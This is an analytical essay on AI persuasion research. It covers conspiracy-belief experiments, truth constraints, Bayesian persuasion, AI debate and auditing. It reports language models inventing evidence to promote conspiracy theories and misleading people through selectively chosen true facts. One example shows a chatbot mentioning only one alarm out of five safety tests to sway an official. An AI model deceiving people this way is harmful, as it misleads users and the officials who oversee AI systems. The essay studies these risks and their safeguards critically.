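Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was given each explanation and argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about something else.

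Belief in the theories fell by about 20% on average. In the first of the two main experiments, it fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. About 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the middle of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was just as large two months later. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview.

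Few persuasive effects last so well. In the contest with expert humans, most of the AI systems' effect on policy opinions had faded months later. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that between a third and a half of the effect in other political experiments remained after one month. One possible reason is that people who learn that a piece of evidence is false have little reason to believe it again, while people who change their minds about tax policy keep hearing good arguments for the other side.

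This result was encouraging because many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories met emotional needs and that facts could do little to weaken belief in them. But the model argued only against the theories, so the experiments couldn't show whether being right had helped it persuade people.

### The same skill on the other side

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested AI arguments for and against conspiracy theories on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to have a model argue for it or against it.

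The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to be truthful. The fourth used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief, in points on a 0 to 100 scale, for every model except GPT-5.2, which behaved differently from the rest.

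| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models could lie, neither side had a consistent advantage. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards hardly mattered, since the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o made up evidence for this, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

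In the first two experiments, people who heard the case for a theory also rated the arguments stronger and more informative than did people who heard the case against one. Costello and colleagues think that listeners respond to anything that looks like a fact, because they can't check accuracy in the middle of a conversation.

The truth still had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. In the fourth, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. Among those who heard the case against it, the share who would publish a supportive post fell by 24 percentage points. No model that argued for a theory raised that share by more than 9 points. People may be more careful about what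 they tell others than about what they believe, though nobody in the experiment published anything.

False beliefs were also easy to correct. After the conversations that promoted a theory, a model told participants which claims had been false. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. The participant who had reached 99% dropped to 10%. But these corrections came immediately, from a system with a record of every false claim. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may not hear a correction for months, if ever.

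### Telling the model to be accurate

A truth constraint is an instruction or training that limits a model to claims it has good reason to think accurate. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be both accurate and persuasive, and always to use truthful arguments. When it promoted theories under this constraint, 6% of its claims were clearly false, compared with 23% without it, and its effect on belief was about three fifths smaller.

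The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the others, it argued for the theory but was only about two thirds as persuasive as without the instruction. By a rough calculation, each change accounts for about half of the lost effect.

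The case against the theories, which was the better-supported side, stayed about as persuasive as before, and the researchers detected no loss from greater accuracy. In the experiments on British political issues, by contrast, the changes that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate.

GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had a truth constraint, even though its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. It promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, argued against it in 63% and declined to take part in 16%, so people who talked to it ended up believing the theory 14 points less. Only 4% of its claims in these conversations were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists spreading falsehoods, but three of the four developers had not done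 so.

These results would be a poor guide to a subject where the facts don't clearly favour one side. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, so GPT-4o had little accurate evidence to offer for them. People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction and people who think it is unlikely can both find plenty of accurate evidence, so a truth constraint might weaken neither case. GPT-5.2's refusals carry a related risk, because a model that rejects whatever it learned in training to treat as a fringe belief could reject an unpopular warning that is right.

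### Misleading with the truth

Even under the truth constraint, arguments for the theories raised belief in them by 4.6 points on average, and by 5.1 in the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims. A model can promote a false theory by mentioning only the suspicious facts, leaving out their innocent explanation, or placing two unrelated facts side by side. Costello and colleagues distinguish between the "local" truth of each claim and the "global" truth of the conclusion. Their results suggest that a model can make mostly true claims while arguing for a largely false conclusion.

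This is selective disclosure, which people used long before chatbots. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for how models with a goal distort true facts, draws on earlier research into human communication. That research found that the wording and order of true statements, and even the precision of a number, can change how people interpret them.

Persuaders who are free to lie seldom rely on misleading truths alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined 3,563 conversations in which a person or a model tried to get someone to choose a particular answer. Models made false statements in 51% of their conversations and misleading ones in 37%, but only 1.4% of all the conversations contained misleading statements without false ones. The odds that the persuader succeeded were 58% higher when a conversation contained misleading statements, after accounting for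 other features such as flattery. A persuader who has to stop lying could therefore still turn to misleading truths.

### An honest test with too many alarms

Selective disclosure can persuade even a listener who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the persuader is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge, and the same numbers apply equally well to an AI safety decision.

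Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and will restrict it if that chance reaches 50%. A messenger, perhaps a campaign group's chatbot, has the goal of getting the system restricted. The messenger can't lie about the result of a safety test but can choose which test to run. The best choice is a test that always raises the alarm when the system is dangerous, and also raises it 3/7 of the time when the system is safe. This is what would happen with 100 such systems:

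| Result | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| No alarm | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half of the systems that set off the alarm are dangerous, so an alarm raises the official's estimate to exactly 50% and she restricts the system. She therefore restricts 60% of the systems, although she knows only 30% are dangerous. She would have restricted 30% with a perfect test and none with no test.

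Nobody lied to the official, and she reasoned correctly. Sound reasoning requires only that her estimates average out to the 30% she began with, and they do, because she ends at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in the other 40. Within that limit, the messenger gets the most restrictions by making every alarm just strong enough to persuade her to impose one.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the test hasn't helped the official, because she is now wrong about 30 safe systems instead of the 30 dangerous ones she would have misjudged without it.

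A company can use the same method to reassure the official. Suppose she is more cautious and restricts any system with more than a 20% chance of being dangerous. Without a test, she would restrict all 100. The company chooses a test that clears every safe system and 7 in 12 of the dangerous ones. A cleared system then has exactly a 20% chance of being dangerous, so she allows it. As a result, she restricts only 12.5% of all the systems.

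Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the messenger must report the result, whatever it is, and that the listener knows how the test works. A chatbot that picks which facts to mention has more freedom. Suppose it has an ordinary test that gives a false alarm for 10% of safe systems. If it runs this test five times on a safe system, it has a 41% chance of getting at least one alarm, almost the same as 3/7. It could then mention only that alarm. Its report would be true, but the official could interpret it correctly only if she knew about the other four runs.

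The mathematics requires a list of all the possible states of the world. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on LessWrong, one contributor thought this would usually be impossible to produce in practice. That makes the exact percentages unreliable outside the example, and the listener would find it even harder to work out how much to discount what she hears.

### Sceptical listeners and rival messengers

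A listener who demands stronger evidence can get a better test. If the official restricts a system only when she is at least 75% sure it is dangerous, the messenger has to reduce the false alarms from 30 to 10. The official then restricts 40 systems, 30 of them dangerous, and is right about 90 of the 100 systems instead of 70.

This works only if the messenger knows the official's standard and can change the test to meet it. If only the original test is available, an alarm still means a 50% chance of danger, and an official who insists on 75% will ignore every alarm, including the 30 real ones. Scepticism is therefore a better defence when the persuader can supply more evidence.

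A rival messenger can help too. Someone who opposes restrictions has a reason to retest the 60 systems that set off the alarm and point out the safe ones. Wu and Ye tested this on people in a laboratory in *Competition in Persuasion*. A lone messenger used the noisy test, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict, and the listener went along with it. When two rivals presented evidence one after the other, they revealed more in total, and the first relied less on the noisy test.

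The rivals may not need to answer each other. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) proves that a listener who can choose between messengers gets the full benefit of their information, as long as the messengers are at least slightly unsure of one another's preferences. Similarly, a customer might get an honest repair quote because the garage can't be sure what a competitor would say.

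Competition is less useful when the messengers want the same thing or only one of them has the evidence. Two AI companies may compete for customers but both prefer weak regulation. A critic can't retest a model without access to it, and can't dispute data the company has redacted.

### Making the model give both sides

A developer could require one model to present both sides instead of relying on a rival. In an experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, ordinary chatbots tended to move opinion the same way as balanced group discussion had in deliberative polls, which gives some hope that this could work.

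However, the chatbots also left people's opinions slightly more spread out, which the polls had not done. The increase may be due to chance, since the spread did not differ clearly from the control group's. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more often than a group of fellow citizens would, although they can't confirm this from their data.

Someone also has to decide what counts as balanced. In a deliberative poll, experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make this choice from a neutral position. The polls also go out of date, especially on AI. The poll on chatbots took place in 2023, before AI agents were breaking into companies' systems, so a model that moved people towards the poll's conclusions today might be steering them towards opinions the participants would no longer hold.

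Hewitt and colleagues also advise against training models to match the polls. A model rewarded for moving opinion in the approved direction might learn to do so by flattering people.

### Letting two models argue

In an AI debate, two models argue opposite sides and a human judge decides who is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single AI adviser on claims about Covid-19. Some judges accepted the scientific consensus and others doubted it. Debate made the judges more accurate than the adviser did, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

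A lone adviser was least useful when it agreed with the judge. The judges were right 60.0% of the time before hearing from an adviser who shared their view and 61.3% afterwards. Among those who accepted the consensus, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 59.5%. An adviser also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right. A chatbot that people consult because they expect it to agree with them may therefore raise their confidence without making them much more accurate.

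Debate helped people who already accepted the scientific consensus more than it helped sceptics, although it made sceptics less overconfident. Debate is also more work for the listener, so a busy minister might ask another AI system to judge it instead. That might be a mistake, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) concludes that weaker models don't learn from a debate as people do.

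The Covid-19 claims had known answers, so researchers could tell when debate led people to the truth. When the topic was human extinction from AI, they could tell that the judges had changed their minds, but not whether this was only because one debater was better at arguing.

### Do warnings help?

A simpler safeguard is to warn people. In Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a model tried to change the political views of 3,208 Americans. Some first read that language models can sound confident without being accurate, can be instructed to persuade, and may emphasise one side. Those who read the warning changed their views about half as much as those who didn't. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no clear further difference.

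In another 2026 study, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' own views moved towards it. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but "nothing helped", one researcher says in UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*.

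The difference may be how easily people could recognize the persuasion. Someone who has read a warning can treat a chatbot's argument as a sales pitch. An autocompleted sentence doesn't feel like an argument, and it becomes part of the writer's own text once they accept it. Officials who draft memos with an AI assistant are closer to the autocomplete case, as were the analysts who repeated their agent's points without saying where they came from.

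Warnings about an AI's bias can also make people resist accurate corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to be truthful, tried to correct it. Some participants had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strongest version of this warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side, made the correction 28% less effective. Participants who saw it wrote more and argued back.

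A warning can make people discount good arguments as well as bad ones. Someone could therefore discredit an honest chatbot about AI risk just by telling people whose side it is on. A campaign group should still disclose who runs its chatbot, since hiding this would be misleading, but it should expect disclosure to make even its best arguments less persuasive.

### Shorter answers and visible sources

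A developer could also make a model write shorter messages more slowly. This removed the AI systems' advantage over well-coached human debaters, and it gives the listener fewer claims to check. But it makes the model less persuasive without making it more accurate. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o made only about 12 or 13 substantial factual claims per conversation, and listeners still couldn't tell the true ones from the false. Short messages also leave less room for caveats. A model with 50 words to describe a survey of AI researchers may have to leave out that only one in ten replied.

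Links to sources, like Stampy's, let a suspicious listener catch an invented claim, but they are weak protection against selective disclosure. In the example with five tests, the chatbot could link to a genuine report of the one alarm. To discover the omission, the official would have to ask for a list of all the tests, and the chatbot would have to be required to provide it.

### Removing the instruction to persuade

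Perhaps the simplest restriction is not to give the model a side. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, measured the political positions of 43 models and then had American voters discuss a policy issue with a model. A model instructed to argue for one side moved people more than 10 percentage points further than a model without such instructions. When the model had no such instructions, the researchers detected no movement towards its own position, and they could rule out any effect large enough to meet the threshold they had set in advance for one that mattered.

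This can be consistent with the results from Hewitt and colleagues, in which many people said that an ordinary chatbot had changed their views, because the two teams measured different things. If a conversation about energy makes some people keener on nuclear power and others less keen, many people have changed their minds, but their average view may not have moved towards the model's position. We would hope for roughly this pattern from an adviser who informs people and lets them draw their own conclusions.

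Requiring accuracy isn't enough to hold a model to evidence-based argument. GPT-4.1 was instructed to be both truthful and persuasive when it corrected economic misconceptions, and about a third of the people who had firmly held a misconception abandoned it completely. The instruction to persuade seems fine when economists largely agree on the answer. On a disputed subject, it may be a bigger problem than any individual false claim, because it can lead the model to select the true claims that favor its side.

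Dropping the instruction doesn't guarantee a fair answer, because a model may have learned a bias in training. It also disappoints anyone who wants a chatbot to win support for a law, though it would suit a campaign willing to let people look at the evidence and disagree.

### Who would check?

Someone has to decide whether a model is keeping to these restrictions, which is getting easier for individual claims. Costello and colleagues used a model with web access to check 95,707 claims from their first three experiments. An auditor could check a chatbot's claims about AI risk in the same way to find out how often it misquotes surveys or invents accidents.

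Checking whether a set of true claims gives a fair impression is harder than checking each claim. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, judges looked for many features in each conversation and agreed least about which statements were misleading. Their agreement on this was 0.36 by one measure and 0.44 by another, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Those conversations were about questions with right and wrong answers. Judges assessing arguments about AI risk would probably agree even less if they also disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

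The obvious auditors all have a stake in the result. AI companies know their models best but have products to sell, and a campaign group wants to defend its own conclusion. A government agency might be under pressure from ministers who have already chosen a policy. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a similar problem, in which a central bank reports on the economy but a politician may have secretly dictated the report. Businesses can't tell whether this happened, so they have to treat even an honest report with suspicion.

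An automated auditor would face the same suspicion. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* found that people who distrusted AI saw an AI fact-checker as more biased, and that evidence of its accuracy reassured them less. The people most worried about AI may therefore be the hardest to convince that an AI system has described their worries fairly.

People who disagree about AI risk could do some of the checking together. Before seeing any of the chatbot's answers, each side would list the facts it thinks a fair briefing must include. Auditors would then put legislators' questions to the chatbot and count how many facts from each list it mentioned. This would catch a chatbot that made no false statements but left out everything one side thought important, though it would not show whether extinction is likely. People would first have to agree on who counts as a side, and each side would have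 to update its list often.
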